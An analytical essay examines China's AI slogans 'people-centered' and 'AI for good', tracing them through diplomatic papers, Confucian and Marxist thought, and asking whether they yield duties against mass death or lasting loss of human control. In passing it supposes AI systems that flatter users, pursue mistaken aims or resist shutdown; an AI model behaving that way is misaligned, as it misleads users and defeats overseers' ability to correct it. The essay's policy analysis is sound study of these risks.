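# "People-centered" and "AI for good": can China's official AI slogan and its Confucian companions carry catastrophic risk?

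## The slogan, its sources and the question it raises

Chinese officials use the phrases "people-centered approach" (以人为本) and "AI for good" (智能向善), often together, to state what artificial intelligence is for. The first literally means "taking people as the root" and the second "intelligence oriented toward goodness". Both appear in diplomatic papers and in commentary on them, and Chinese writers on AI ethics often add an appeal to harmony, drawn from Confucian thought. The theme was current in July 2026, when CCTV News titled its report on President Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech about AI *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026).

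The standard source for both phrases is the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals to other governments that Xi announced on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. The English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has a preamble and eleven legally non-binding proposals. The first is on the people-centered approach, the second on national sovereignty, and the third on AI for good.

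Under the people-centered approach, the Ministry sets one goal, the well-being of humanity, and two preconditions. These are "social security", which here means the safety of society, not pensions, and respect for humanity's rights and interests. The Ministry says AI should then develop in a way that benefits human civilization, and it encourages uses such as work on climate change and biodiversity. The clause therefore makes safety a condition of pursuing benefits, but it does not specify which dangers count or who decides when a benefit is not worth the loss of safety.

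Under "AI for good," the Ministry asks countries to respect international law and common values ranging from peace to freedom. The dangers it lists there are all caused by people: misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organized crime, which it asks countries to fight, and military use of AI, where it asks them to be prudent.

The possibility that AI might escape human control comes up in the fifth proposal, which concerns testing. The Ministry wants research and development bodies to make AI more explainable and predictable, and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The wording is just as absolute in the Chinese original, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*: 始终处于人类控制之下, "from first to last under human control". The Ministry does not describe how control could fail or how anyone would know that it had, and it does not define the "risk levels" on which testing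 should be based.

Three months earlier, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had been more concrete. At the Security Council's first open meeting on AI, he wanted the international community to ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur and that people can press the stop button at critical moments (China Daily, 2023). The Initiative does not include a stop button. It also contains nothing on biological weapons, although Zhang asked the UN to distribute it under five agenda items, one of which was the treaty banning them, in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023).

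The two phrases appear separately in the full text of the Initiative. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs joined them in its summary, where a single sentence covers both the people-centered approach and AI for the good of humanity. From here on, "the slogan" refers to that pairing.

### "People-centered": from statecraft to Party doctrine

The Chinese phrase appears in the *Guanzi*, an ancient collection of political and economic essays traditionally attributed to Guan Zhong, a minister of the seventh century BCE, though later writers produced most of it. The passage is advice to a ruler who wants to dominate the other states. He must begin by taking people as the root, because the state is firm when the root is in order and in danger when it is in disorder. The people's welfare matters here in large part because the state's survival depends on it.

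Mencius, the Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, ranked the people first, the altars of soil and grain (the symbols of the state) second, and the ruler last, and he defended the overthrow of a tyrant. The line that the people are the root of the state comes from another classic, the *Book of Documents*, but later readers combined it with Mencius's ranking and called the resulting doctrine *minben* (民本), "the people as root". Under this doctrine, rulers must feed and protect the people and lose their right to rule if they fail badly enough, but the people have no regular means of choosing their rulers.

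The Communist Party took up "people-centered" in October 2003, a year after Hu Jintao became its general secretary. Officials had pursued growth above almost everything else for two decades, and the Central Committee now called for development that would be comprehensive, coordinated and sustainable, with people as the root. Hu called this the Scientific Outlook on Development. At the 2007 Party congress, he said that development was its first essential and the people-centered approach was its core. So by the time the phrase reached AI policy, it already stood for a compromise that addressed the harms of growth but still put growth first.

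### "AI for good": Geneva, Tencent and a weapons treaty

"AI for good" has a much shorter history, and part of it lies outside China. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for telecommunications, held its first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva in 2017. Two years later, the ITU's deputy head told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, near Shanghai, that the summits exist to generate AI projects that speed progress toward the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and that more Chinese companies should attend (Johnson 2019, in *WIC2019*). Johnson mentioned concerns about work, privacy and trust, but none about catastrophe.

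By then the Chinese internet company Tencent had started a parallel campaign. In March 2019 its founder, Pony Ma, submitted a motion on "Tech for Good" (科技向善) at China's annual national political meetings. That spring a Tencent executive applied the idea to AI in a speech in Dubai (Lau 2019, *Use of technology must be responsible, benefit the people*). The talk's Chinese title, which Huanqiu (2019) printed, began with "AI向善". The official phrase is the same except that it uses the Chinese word for intelligence in place of "AI". Lau quoted Stephen Hawking's warning that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, then spent most of the speech on medical diagnosis, tutoring, smart cities and AI-assisted cucumber farming.

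In November 2019 Tencent made the idea its mission in *Value for Users, Tech for Good*. Pandaily's *Tencent Renews Company Mission and Vision* translated the first half as "User-centered", which makes the motto's resemblance to the later slogan, "People-centered" and "AI for good", easier to see. The resemblance suggests that the pattern was familiar before diplomats used it, but does not prove that officials copied a corporate motto.

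Xi gave "tech for good" official standing in a May 2021 speech to the country's leading scientists. Xi (2021) called technology a sharp tool for development that may also become a source of risk, asked for foresight about social and ethical problems, and called for a culture of tech for good. The phrase returned in the Chinese government's central policy document on research ethics, the *Opinion on Strengthening Science and Technology Ethics Governance* (2022). In *Building "AI for Good" Community with Shared Future*, the Tsinghua University scholars Zhu and Chen (2022) cited that document's call for a culture and mechanism of tech for good and linked it directly to AI for good.

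Official use of the full pair goes back at least to December 2021, when China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted a position paper on military AI to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiaries. According to Huanqiu's *中国就规范人工智能军事应用发声!* (2021), the paper called on states to uphold the principles of 以人为本 and 智能向善. Readers of the English version, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), could easily miss the pair, because the translators rendered "people-centered" as a request to put people's well-being "front and center".

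In November 2022 both phrases appeared side by side in English in the Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022). Wang (2022) reported in *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence* that the paper went to a meeting of the same weapons convention, but it also covers civilian AI. The government advised states to bear worst-case scenarios in mind. It also advised them to require developers to keep AI under human control at all times and avoid the premature use of technologies with serious consequences.

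In the 2021 paper, human control means that people must command the weapon and be able to suspend it at any moment. The Chinese government's later UN submission on military AI, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, puts control of weapons under the heading "people-centered", along with human dignity and human rights. Chinese diplomats have thus used the phrase, when discussing weapons, to include a duty to keep command of a machine, but the general Initiative of 2023 puts that duty in a separate proposal.

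"For good" has its own limitation, which comes from its history. Tencent's mission statement describes technology as a tool and its good use as a conscious choice. Zhang Jun similarly told the Security Council that whether AI is good or evil depends on how people use it and regulate it, and on how they balance development with security. This view works very well for misuse but less well for a system that pursues aims nobody chose, because its users may all mean well. Zhang's mention of regulation leaves some room for that case, and the stop button in the same speech shows that the ambassador had at least thought of it.

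### One text under two labels

The people-centered clause of 2023 was largely not new. In June 2019 a committee of experts that advises on China's national AI plan had issued eight principles, the National New Generation AI Governance Specialist Committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), in English the Governance Principles. The first has the title "harmony and friendliness" (和谐友好). Beside the later clause it looks like this:

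| Element | "Harmony and friendliness", 2019 | "People-centered approach", 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Common well-being of humankind (人类共同福祉) | The same words |
| Preconditions | Social security; human rights and interests (保障社会安全、尊重人类权益) | The same words |
| Direction | Serve the progress of human civilization | Develop in a way that favors the progress of human civilization |
| Human-machine harmony (人机和谐) | Present | Absent |
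| Ban on abuse and malicious use | Present | Absent here; the AI for good clause covers it |
| Climate and biodiversity | Absent | Present |

In September 2021, between the two texts, the same committee published its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (新一代人工智能伦理规范). The first norm contains both labels: uphold the people-centered approach, and promote harmony and friendliness between humans and machines. The 2023 text dropped harmony and put the people-centered label in its place at the head of the clause.

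Not everyone in China regards the two ideas as interchangeable. Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who briefed the Security Council at the 2023 meeting, listed human-centered AI and "harmonious AI" as different visions in his lecture *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020). If the drafters had seen such a difference, they should have changed the content when they changed the label. Apart from dropping the one phrase about machines, they mostly left it the same. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring a full philosophy from the wording of either label.

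Another change bears directly on catastrophe. The 2019 principles end by calling for continuing research and foresight on the risks of more advanced AI, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humans. The first sentence of the 2023 people-centered clause ends with nearly the same words about benefiting humans, but the Initiative contains no passage on research into more advanced AI.

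The context of the phrase "always under human control" also changed. In the Ethical Norms, it comes at the end of a list of rights to decline an AI service, leave an interaction with AI at any time, and halt a system's operation at any time. Most of these are consumer protections, but the right to halt a system could be much more. CSET, the Georgetown research center that translated the Norms, noted in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) that they include no enforcement method or penalty. By 2023, the phrase no longer came with these rights, and the duty to keep AI under human control lay with developers.

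### Safety, security and the people

Several words in these texts have broader or different meanings in Chinese than their English equivalents do. The most important is *anquan* (安全), which means both safety, as in protection from accidents, and security, as in protection from enemies or disorder. Official translators have alternated between the two. The English version of the 2019 principles on the website of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) has "Safety and Controllability". The 2021 paper on military AI has "security, reliability and manageability", the 2022 paper has "safe, reliable, controllable", and the Initiative has "secure, reliable, controllable". The Chinese gives no ground for inferring that policy moved from safety to security and back again, though a reader who works only in English might infer it.

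The breadth of the word affects arguments, though. Zhang, Zeng and Liu (2023), in *中国式治理现代化视域下的人工智能治理*, call technical *anquan* the floor of AI governance and the starting point of a people-centered approach to technology. They first quote a leadership meeting that listed AI *anquan* with biological, network and data *anquan*, where English would use "security". They then move from state security to product safety without marking the change, arguing that AI must not do serious harm to life, health or property and comparing it to a new drug, which nobody may sell before trials have shown it to be safe.

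"Controllable" (可控) also has a broad meaning. In Xi's 2021 speech to scientists it describes key technologies that China can supply for itself, while in the Ethical Norms it means that people can stop the system. A requirement that AI be "safe and controllable" may therefore concern reliance on foreign chips, political rumors or a machine that resists shutdown, and readers can tell which only from the context.

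Western and Singaporean documents usually use "human-centric" or "human-centered", which contrasts human beings with machines. The Chinese 以人为本 could fairly be translated as "human-centered" too, because 人 is a similarly broad word for a person or human being. "People-centered" sounds closer to 人民, "the people", the political body in whose name the Party governs. Xi's doctrine since 2015 uses 人民 (以人民为中心), and its official English translation is also "people-centered". Zhang and colleagues keep the two senses apart by translating Singapore's principle as 以人为中心, "humans as the center". Their own phrase, 以人为本, appears next to a Party phrase, "the people above all".

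"Humanity" can easily become "the people." The Initiative refers to the rights and interests of humanity, but a month later a China Daily (2023) commentary on it referred to the rights and interests of the people. The difference hardly matters for a policy on hospital software, but it may matter for catastrophic risk, because an AI disaster could destroy humanity, while "the people" are a population that a government both protects and keeps in order.

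### What would count as an answer

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass death or of a lasting loss of human control over the future. It would include an engineered pandemic that AI helped someone start, or AI systems that acted outside human direction and that nobody could ever correct. It does not include fatal self-driving car crashes, fraud, job losses or a wave of false news, however much harm they do. It also excludes a chatbot that ignores its instructions until an engineer switches it off, because that loss of control is trivial.

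Almost any government will declare that AI should be safe, so a declaration alone proves little. A stricter test is whether a text has catastrophic-risk content. To pass, it must name a catastrophic danger, describe how it could arise, set a measure or threshold against it, and make someone responsible.

Here is an invented rule that passes: "An AI model could guide an untrained person through making a virus deadlier, and so cause mass death. Before release, the developer must compare novices who use the model with novices who do not. If the model raises their success rate on the test tasks by more than a tenth, the developer may not release it." Here is an invented sentence that fails: "All parties should guard against extreme risks and ensure that AI remains safe, controllable and beneficial to humankind." It doesn't name the danger, explain how it could come about, provide a way to measure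 it, or make any particular party responsible.

The Initiative's clause on human control falls between these examples. It implies a danger and makes developers responsible, but it has no path and no threshold. Short diplomatic declarations rarely contain thresholds in any country, so this is not damning in itself. The test applies mainly to the frameworks, standards and rules that Chinese authorities have issued under the slogan, where such detail would belong.

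The question is whether people who reason from the slogan and the Confucian ideas that accompany it will arrive at definite duties to prevent mass death or a lasting loss of control over AI, or whether those duties have to come from somewhere else. The official view is that they will, because benefit and safety are a single duty and AI that endangers people cannot be people-centered. Defenders of a Confucian approach see harmony as a distinct ethics of relationships that can guide how humans and machines should live together. Sceptics reply that people who use this language tend to focus on social benefit and political order rather than catastrophe. A fourth view is that the slogan is broad enough to cover whatever risks experts persuade officials to add.

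## The official case: benefit and safety as one duty

Defenders of the slogan reason that AI exists to serve people, so a government can fail them either by leaving AI's benefits unused or by letting AI harm or rule them. Doctors similarly exist to serve patients, and they break the same duty whether they withhold a working treatment or give an untested one that poisons the patient.

Readers who come to AI from the safety side may underrate the first failure. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *中国式现代化视域下人工智能发展的价值旨归*, take a Marxist view of what AI is for, and much of their answer concerns ordinary services such as remote diagnosis for villages that lack specialists. They hold that AI must not become a tool for capital to chase profit, or serve only certain regions and groups. Chen Zhimin (2026), a vice president of Fudan University in Shanghai, applies similar reasoning to countries in *AI for good,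 co-creating the future* and argues that all of them should have equal rights to develop and use AI. On this view, delaying AI for safety always does some harm, because a people-centered policy has to count the patients whom a diagnostic system would have saved.

Officials sum up the argument as "coordinate development and security" (统筹发展和安全), where "security" is again the broad word *anquan*. Xi repeated the formula on 8 July 2026 to an assembly of the country's scientists, in a speech that Wen Ping (2026) quotes in *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans*. It rules out pursuing either aim alone but leaves open which should give way when they conflict. Zhang, Zeng and Liu's comparison of AI to a new drug is stricter because it puts proof of safety first, an order that "coordinate" permits but does not require.

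### The *Qiushi* essay

*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, published the essay on 15 July 2026, two days before Xi's Shanghai speech. Wen Ping is a pen name for commentary in the journal. An essay in *Qiushi* shows which arguments the Party is willing to print under its own name, but it is not a regulation.

Wen starts from three worries. People may stop judging for themselves and defer to an algorithm's predictions, their work may shrink to labeling data and tuning processes, and they may lose the ability to tell real text, images and video from fabricated ones. Wen regards the underlying question, whether technology serves people or people submit to it, as very old. None of these worries involves mass death or requires a machine to do anything its makers did not intend.

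The essay criticizes the belief that algorithms can and should run business, society and the design of institutions. Wen blames this belief on "Western instrumental rationalism", an idea from the German sociologist Max Weber. Chen Yun (2026) explains in *AI时代的数智治理* that instrumental reason means finding the most efficient way to reach a goal, whether or not the goal is worth reaching, while value rationality starts from whether the goal is right. Wen's criticism applies to machines at least as well as to a culture. A system trained to maximize a score is close to pure instrumental reason, and much AI safety research concerns what happens when the score leaves out something people need. Wen does not make that connection, but others could use it to argue from the essay for technical safety.

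Wen then turns to Marx, and the argument depends on two terms that Lu and Zhang also use. Objectification (对象化) means that people put their own powers into a thing they make, as an inventor puts skill into a loom. Alienation (异化) occurs when the thing comes to dominate them, as when a factory owner uses the loom to set the weaver's pace and the weaver ends up serving the machine. For Wen, AI is an objectification like any other. However elaborate the model or large the computing cluster, it remains stored-up human labor and an extension of human intellect, and it should not come to dominate people.

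The loom, however, has no aims of its own. Its owner uses it to dominate the weaver, and Chinese Marxists have drawn very different lessons from that. Yuan (2021), in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, attributes both the benefits and the risks of AI to how people use it, and attributes that use to the mode of production. Liu (2021), in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论*, argues that people become enslaved to things when capital uses machines for profit, and that only public ownership offers a way out. Wang Shuixing (2022), in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的“新确证”*, goes furthest, calling talk of the singularity and the end of humanity "counterfactual". Wang expects AI to end wage labor and the capitalist class instead.

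The official case is weakest when it attributes the whole danger of AI to private ownership, which implies that a socialist country has little to fear. Profit does give companies a reason to skip safety tests, but a state laboratory in a hurry also has reasons to skip them, and a system that learned the wrong aim would have done so whoever owned the servers. Wen does not blame capitalism in the essay, insists that the worry is not needless, and demands rules for companies operating in China now.

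Wen uses the word "tool" ambiguously. In the passage on Marx, Wen treats AI as a tool by nature, which no amount of computing power will change, but the title says people must make sure it stays one. The title makes sense only if AI could stop being a tool, and elsewhere Wen plainly thinks it could, at least in its effects. A reader who takes the Marx passage literally might conclude that loss of control (失控) is impossible by definition, but the title implies that people have to work to keep control.

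### The Way and the vessel

Wen's classical argument starts from a distinction in the *Book of Changes*, an ancient divination text, between the Way (道), which is above form, and the implement (器), which is below form. The Way is roughly the purpose and order that things ought to follow, and the implement is any concrete thing. Wen adds that people get full use of the implement when the Way governs it, but that the Way is lost when the implement takes its place. Cook Ding in the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, who carves an ox with his spirit more than his eyes, illustrates the right relation because he has the knife in his hand and the Way in his heart.

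The line from the *Book of Changes* only distinguishes the Way from implements, so ranking the Way higher needs a separate defense. The seventeenth-century philosopher Wang Fuzhi argued nearly the reverse, that there is no Way apart from implements and there was no Way of archery before there were bows and arrows. If he is right, people cannot fully settle how to use a machine until they have experience with it, which is a problem when some mistakes may be irreversible. Wang Qian (2026) takes a more practical approach, combining the principle of guiding technique by the Way with periodic reflection and adjustment, which would help with mistakes that leave time for correction.

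Confucius's remark that "the gentleman is not a vessel" (君子不器) uses the same character, 器, as the implement in the *Book of Changes*. A vessel has one use, and Wen reads the line to mean that a cultivated person should not be limited to one function and should develop broad knowledge and virtue. Together, the two quotations support the essay's concern that people who spend their days labeling data for a machine have become implements, a category that should include AI but not people.

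General-purpose AI weakens this argument. If a vessel is something with only one use, a system that writes software, proves theorems and gives medical advice is hardly a vessel either. Wen could still distinguish people from AI, because the essay also locates what is human in feeling the warmth of life and asking what it means. These are good reasons to value people, but they are not reasons to expect that a very capable system will remain under their command.

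### From slogan to institutions

Wen's most concrete fear is that AI may gain the power to decide who receives information, resources and opportunities, while ordinary people can neither understand how it decides nor challenge it. Wen writes that people would then be data nodes instead of masters of technology, and society would be a giant testing ground for algorithms. The essay calls this loss the dissolution of human subjectivity (人的主体性), meaning people's standing as those who judge and decide. Its main contribution to a theory of safety is probably that it treats the loss as a danger to guard against, and not just as a cultural regret.

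Wen concedes that without values to guide it and institutions to constrain it, "technology for good" can "only remain a slogan". Wen therefore calls for laws on data collection, algorithmic decisions and model evaluation, and for ethics review from research through to use. Wen also argues that companies should carry the main responsibility, with effective ways of holding them to account, and that the public should learn enough about AI to question its recommendations. Throughout, the technology must stay traceable, explainable and accountable.

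These demands partly meet the test for catastrophic-risk content. They make companies responsible, describe how people could lose their standing, and include model evaluation, which is the right place to look for dangerous abilities. But Wen does not say what an evaluator should look for or what result should stop a release. An essay of this kind is unlikely to contain a numerical threshold, but it could have named a pandemic or a system that resists shutdown as something for the evaluator to rule out, and it names neither.

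### Reassuring people and enlarging them

In August 2025 the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) called for faster adoption of AI across almost every part of the economy and society. Lu and Zhang quote its request that philosophers and social scientists develop a theoretical system of AI for good. *“以人为本”推动“智能向善”治理逻辑的文明叙事*, from a South China Normal University journal, links the two halves of the slogan by presenting the people-centered approach as the means of bringing about AI for good, on the grounds that AI can both enable people and replace them.

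The most developed attempt is *放心与放大* ("Reassurance and Enlargement"; Yang and Li, 2026), a short companion volume to a Fudan University report for the 2026 World AI Conference. The wording of its two aims again comes from a Tencent motto, "reassure people, enlarge people" (让人放心，把人放大), which the company's research institute coined early that year. The volume carries a disclaimer that its views are not the institute's.

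For Yang and Li, an AI system needs more than good performance to reassure people. People must also be able to understand the basis of its judgments, intervene in them, and trace who is responsible when it does damage. Each condition depends on the one before, since nobody can usefully object to a decision whose grounds are hidden. Intervention includes the right to demand a human review or halt the process, and efficiency may not override that right. Their examples are a refused loan, a medical diagnosis and a judge's sentence.

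Enlargement means that AI extends what people can do. Yang and Li offer a test that researchers could run, which is to take the technology away and see whether the person has kept or gained the ability to solve the same kind of problem alone. A student whose essays improve only while the chatbot is open would fail this test. Yang and Li also warn against models that flatter users by agreeing with their false beliefs, and they want developers to optimize for people's real interests instead of a proxy such as approval. This is a familiar problem in AI alignment, the work of getting systems to pursue what people intend, though the volume's argument starts from human dignity.

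The volume also improves on "coordinate development and security" by ranking the two aims. Reassurance is the minimum requirement and enlargement is the goal, so a gain in capability cannot justify a loss of human standing. Reassurance alone would produce cautious rules that leave people no more capable than before, while enlargement alone would produce an efficient order in which people have little chance to appeal. This is the best form of the one-duty argument because it accounts for both failures and gives reassurance priority when the two aims conflict.

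Yang and Li doubt that people will notice when they cross that limit. They compare AI to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, in which a family wishes for money and receives it as compensation for their son's death. They argue that AI's benefits appear before its harms, that the harms go deeper than a drop in performance, and that designers can see them better than users can. A check on results will therefore come too late, so institutions have to monitor the process as it unfolds. In the volume, they cite only one review article for the claim that overuse weakens independent thought, which is less support than their reasoning deserves.

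The same group is much less comfortable than Wen with calling AI a "tool". In the main report, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the tool view short-sighted because it hides how a very capable AI would differ from a tool. They propose a contract that would give a superintelligent system and a person who has refused enhancement equal votes, because people could not force such a system to obey. Yang had earlier told Xinmin Weekly (2025) that designers should give humanoid robots firm basic values but should not restrict their capacity to evolve. Rejecting the tool view can thus make a writer more alert to danger but less committed to human control. Wen's insistence on mastery looks safer here, provided that someone works out how to enforce it.

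### A rival to catastrophe or a slow form of it?

The danger described most clearly in this body of writing is that people will stop exercising judgment and then lose the standing to exercise it. A week after Xi's speech, *如果AI代替我们来思考*, in the overseas edition of *People's Daily* (2026), raised the same worry about students, comparing borrowed conclusions to bread that someone else has chewed. Weak essays are not a catastrophe, but the question is whether this loss of judgment, taken to its extreme, would be one.

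The official slogan can cover loss of control. People might permanently lose control without a sudden revolt by machines, by handing over one decision after another because the system does each a little better, until they no longer understand enough to take any of them back. AI safety researchers outside China call this gradual disempowerment. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, lists the weakening of human autonomy and the domination of humans by AI together among the long-term loss-of-control risks that worry the public. This suggests that Chinese readers already see them as stages of the same process.

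The erosion of judgment also makes a sudden failure more dangerous. Yang and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car whose driver must be ready to take over at any moment. The more reliable the car, the less alert and practiced the driver becomes, so the human safeguard is weakest after a long run of success. Zhang Jun's stop button has the same problem, because someone has to notice when to press it, trust their own judgment over the system's, and still know what to do afterward.

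But if officials or company managers still command the systems that allocate loans, jobs and information, most people have lost control, but humanity as a whole has not. Wen's fear of a public that cannot question algorithms would then be justified, though it would be more about political power than about AI escaping human direction. Loss of control is catastrophic in the sense used here only if it also reaches those at the top and nobody can reverse it.

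The argument also doesn't cover mass death through misuse. A person who uses AI to design a pathogen may have excellent judgment and feel enlarged by the technology. Digital literacy will not stop that person, and explainable outputs might even help them. Yang and Li mention engineered pandemics when they survey international warnings but don't return to them when they build their framework.

Chinese humanist writing can address threats to human survival as well as gradual erosion. Han (2019), in *人工智能时代的人文主义*, named the risk that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even eliminate humanity, although the essay's main subject was how human nature is changing. Cheng and Gong, in *A Logical Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence Governance on the Path of Humanism*, describe a "species-level antagonism" between humans and a new kind of intelligent entity. Concern for human standing is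 compatible with concern for human survival but doesn't automatically lead to it. Wen's essay shows how much a writer can say about human standing without addressing survival.

Responding to a slow danger also requires a way to tell how far it has gone. Yang and colleagues borrow one from Han Feizi, the Legalist philosopher of the third century BCE, who told of a physician warning a ruler that he was ill. The ruler denied it while the disease moved from his skin to his flesh to his stomach, and once it reached the marrow the physician gave up. They match these stages to responses, with ethical guidance for the first, increasingly compulsory measures for the next two, and law for the last. That seems backwards for irreversible harm. No treatment works once the disease is in the marrow, so laws saved for that stage would come too late.

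### Who decides what is good

In the official account, law and standards define the "good" in "AI for good". Without a definition, a censor, a hospital and an arms maker could each claim the term. Lu and Zhang describe laws, institutions and ethical norms as guiding AI toward good, and Wen wants institutions to provide the certainty that technology lacks. DW reported that Xi's Shanghai speech also tied human control to laws, monitoring and emergency response.

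The rules on ethics review show how the reply works in practice. *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (Xinmin Evening News, 2025) describes one version of the rules, under which universities, hospitals and companies working on AI are responsible for their own ethics management and should set up a committee if they can. Reviewers look at fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and staff qualifications. Developers must keep logs so that, when something goes wrong, investigators can find the faulty step and the person responsible. Ten government departments issued measures on AI ethics review in 2026.

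This answer is better than critics sometimes admit. Legal systems everywhere use broad words such as "reasonable" and "safe" and leave regulators and courts to define them, and a definition in a standard can change as the technology does. A developer with a biased loan system can learn a good deal from the list above about what to fix. The list works less well for an irreversible disaster, because knowing who was responsible is useful only if there is still time to correct the fault.

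The reply also shifts the burden of proof to anyone who wants stricter rules. If "good" means whatever the rules require, a developer who follows them has satisfied the slogan, even if they omit a catastrophic danger. Someone who wants to add a test for whether an AI system helps with biological weapons cannot rely on that definition, because the current rules do not require the test. They would have to appeal to the rules' purpose of protecting people, which the people-centered half of the slogan supports, and use evidence from elsewhere to show that the danger is real.

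Some writers in the Chinese debate also doubt the reply. Yang and colleagues accept that ethics is weak without binding force and describe how governments and engineers are turning it into law and code, but they judge that these changes will not be enough for superintelligence. Wen recommends reviewing a system across its whole life cycle. Yang and colleagues think such review can easily decline into audit records and checklists, "compliance on paper" (纸面合规) that misses the weakening of human subjectivity and the concentration of power.

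## The Confucian case: harmony as an ethics for AI

Philosophers who work from the Confucian tradition look to relationships before regulations to decide what is "good". They ask what a doctor owes a patient, or a daughter her father, and then what a machine in a similar position would owe. Harmony (和) is their word for relationships that go well, and they offer it as a standard for judging AI independently of current rules.

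### Soup and plain water

In the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, the gentleman harmonizes without merely agreeing, while the petty person agrees without harmonizing. The *Zuozhuan*, an ancient chronicle, illustrates the difference with a soup. In 522 BCE the duke of Qi remarked that only his favorite, Liang Qiuju, was in harmony with him. His minister Yan Ying answered that Liang merely agreed. To make a soup, Yan said, a cook combines water, vinegar, salt and plums with fish and meat, and adds whatever is lacking. A good minister likewise points out what is wrong with a plan the duke likes and what is right with one he dislikes. Yan compared a minister who only repeats the duke's opinion to a cook who seasons water with water, making a soup nobody would eat.

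Harmony in this sense needs difference, so conformity destroys it, although Chinese officials also use the word to mean social stability. *Dao, Harmony and Personhood* (Wong, 2011), an attempt to found a Confucian ethics of technology, borrows two further conditions from the philosopher Kam-por Yu. Harmony cannot come from an unprincipled compromise, in which someone abandons their proper role to keep the peace. No party may overpower the others, just as the drums in an orchestra may not drown out the flutes.

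The contemporary philosopher Chenyang Li has developed the idea furthest. In a passage that Di Toro (2026) quotes in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, Li writes that people have to achieve and maintain harmony "with creative tension". Li contrasts this with Plato's harmony, in which each part must fit an order fixed in advance. For Li, the parties change each other as they adjust, and no arrangement is final. Wong therefore prefers the term "harmonization", because it describes a process rather than a state.

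A cook decides how a soup should taste, whereas in Li's account of harmony the parties have to shape one another. That suits people who can all object to each other, but it is harder to picture when one party is a machine that its owner can retrain overnight.

### The Beijing AI Principles

On 25 May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released fifteen principles for the research, use and governance of AI. Yi Zeng led the drafting, and Peking and Tsinghua universities endorsed them the same day, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. They are separate from the national principles that followed three weeks later. TechNode explained in *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) that the Ministry of Science and Technology backs the academy and very likely approved the wording, but that the principles are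 not a central government document.

Harmony appears in only one of the fifteen principles, "Harmony and Cooperation". There it means that the people who build and govern AI should work together across disciplines, organizations and regions to avoid a "malicious AI race". Zeng used the word the same way at the release. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) reports his hope that organizations, institutions and countries would cooperate to reach "harmony and optimal symbiosis". Another principle encourages research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence but does not mention harmony.

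The Beijing text changes little for an individual designer, because most of it calls for fair, transparent and robust systems, which a follower of almost any ethics would want. The harmony principle matters more to the head of a laboratory. A head who judges only by consequences may decide to race because the most careful laboratory should get there first. Under the harmony principle, they should instead share what they know about governing AI and try to stop the race.

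In the 2020 lecture on a human-AI society, Zeng traced "optimizing symbiosis" to Confucian harmony and extended it from the self and the family to governments, countries and AI. Zeng compared Confucian harmony with the Japanese *wa*, which involves conformity within a group, and gave the Chinese version the motto "Be in Harmony, yet be different!"

One of Zeng's examples shows how a designer might apply this. Chinese food-delivery companies used an algorithm to set delivery times. When some riders went faster, it applied the faster times to the rest and cut the pay of those who were late, so riders broke traffic rules and risked their lives. A rule-based designer would set a minimum delivery time, and a consequence-based one would include the harm from injuries in the score. Zeng complained that the system did not understand what speeding up meant to a rider. On Li's account of harmony, a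 further remedy is to let riders push back on the times, since in the original system they had to do all the adjusting.

By 2023 Zeng's institute had moved some distance from a people-centered view. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, says the human-centered vision needs refining because people will probably no longer be at the top of "the intelligence pyramid".

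### Harmonious technology

Wong's proposal is broader than Zeng's and covers telephones and social media as much as AI. For online friendship, Wong would start from what friends owe each other and ask whether the technology helps people do it, whereas philosophers had mostly asked whether contact through a screen counts as friendship. A designer would then study the habits that a product creates, at home as well as at work, and keep revising the product as those habits change. In *The Future of Confucian Ethics of Technology*, the epilogue to a book they edited, Wang and Wong (2021) sum up the approach as striving for harmonious technology and harmonious technological practices.

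This differs from checking a product against a list of rules before launch or adding up its benefits afterwards. Wong rejects any fixed ranking of the right over the good and expects no final answers. Wong concedes that this may look vague, but defends it on the grounds that Confucians see ethics as a skill people learn by practice. The defense is fair for a messaging app, but a designer also needs to know when to stop revising a product and withdraw it, and Wong offers no criterion for that.

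Wong (2021) proposes a more definite goal in a later essay, *AI for Social Good, AI for Datong*. Critics of Western "AI for social good" projects had complained that computer scientists rarely say what the social good is, and that people in liberal democracies disagree about it. Wong replies that Confucians have an answer in *datong* (大同), the "Grand Union" of the *Book of Rites*. It is a society in which able people govern for the public, everyone cares for other people's parents and children as well as their own, and nobody needs to shut the outer door. AI for Datong would serve the general public out of care, and would try to change the conditions that produce a problem. To reduce loneliness among the old, for instance, a designer might first try to get the neighbors to visit before building a companion robot.

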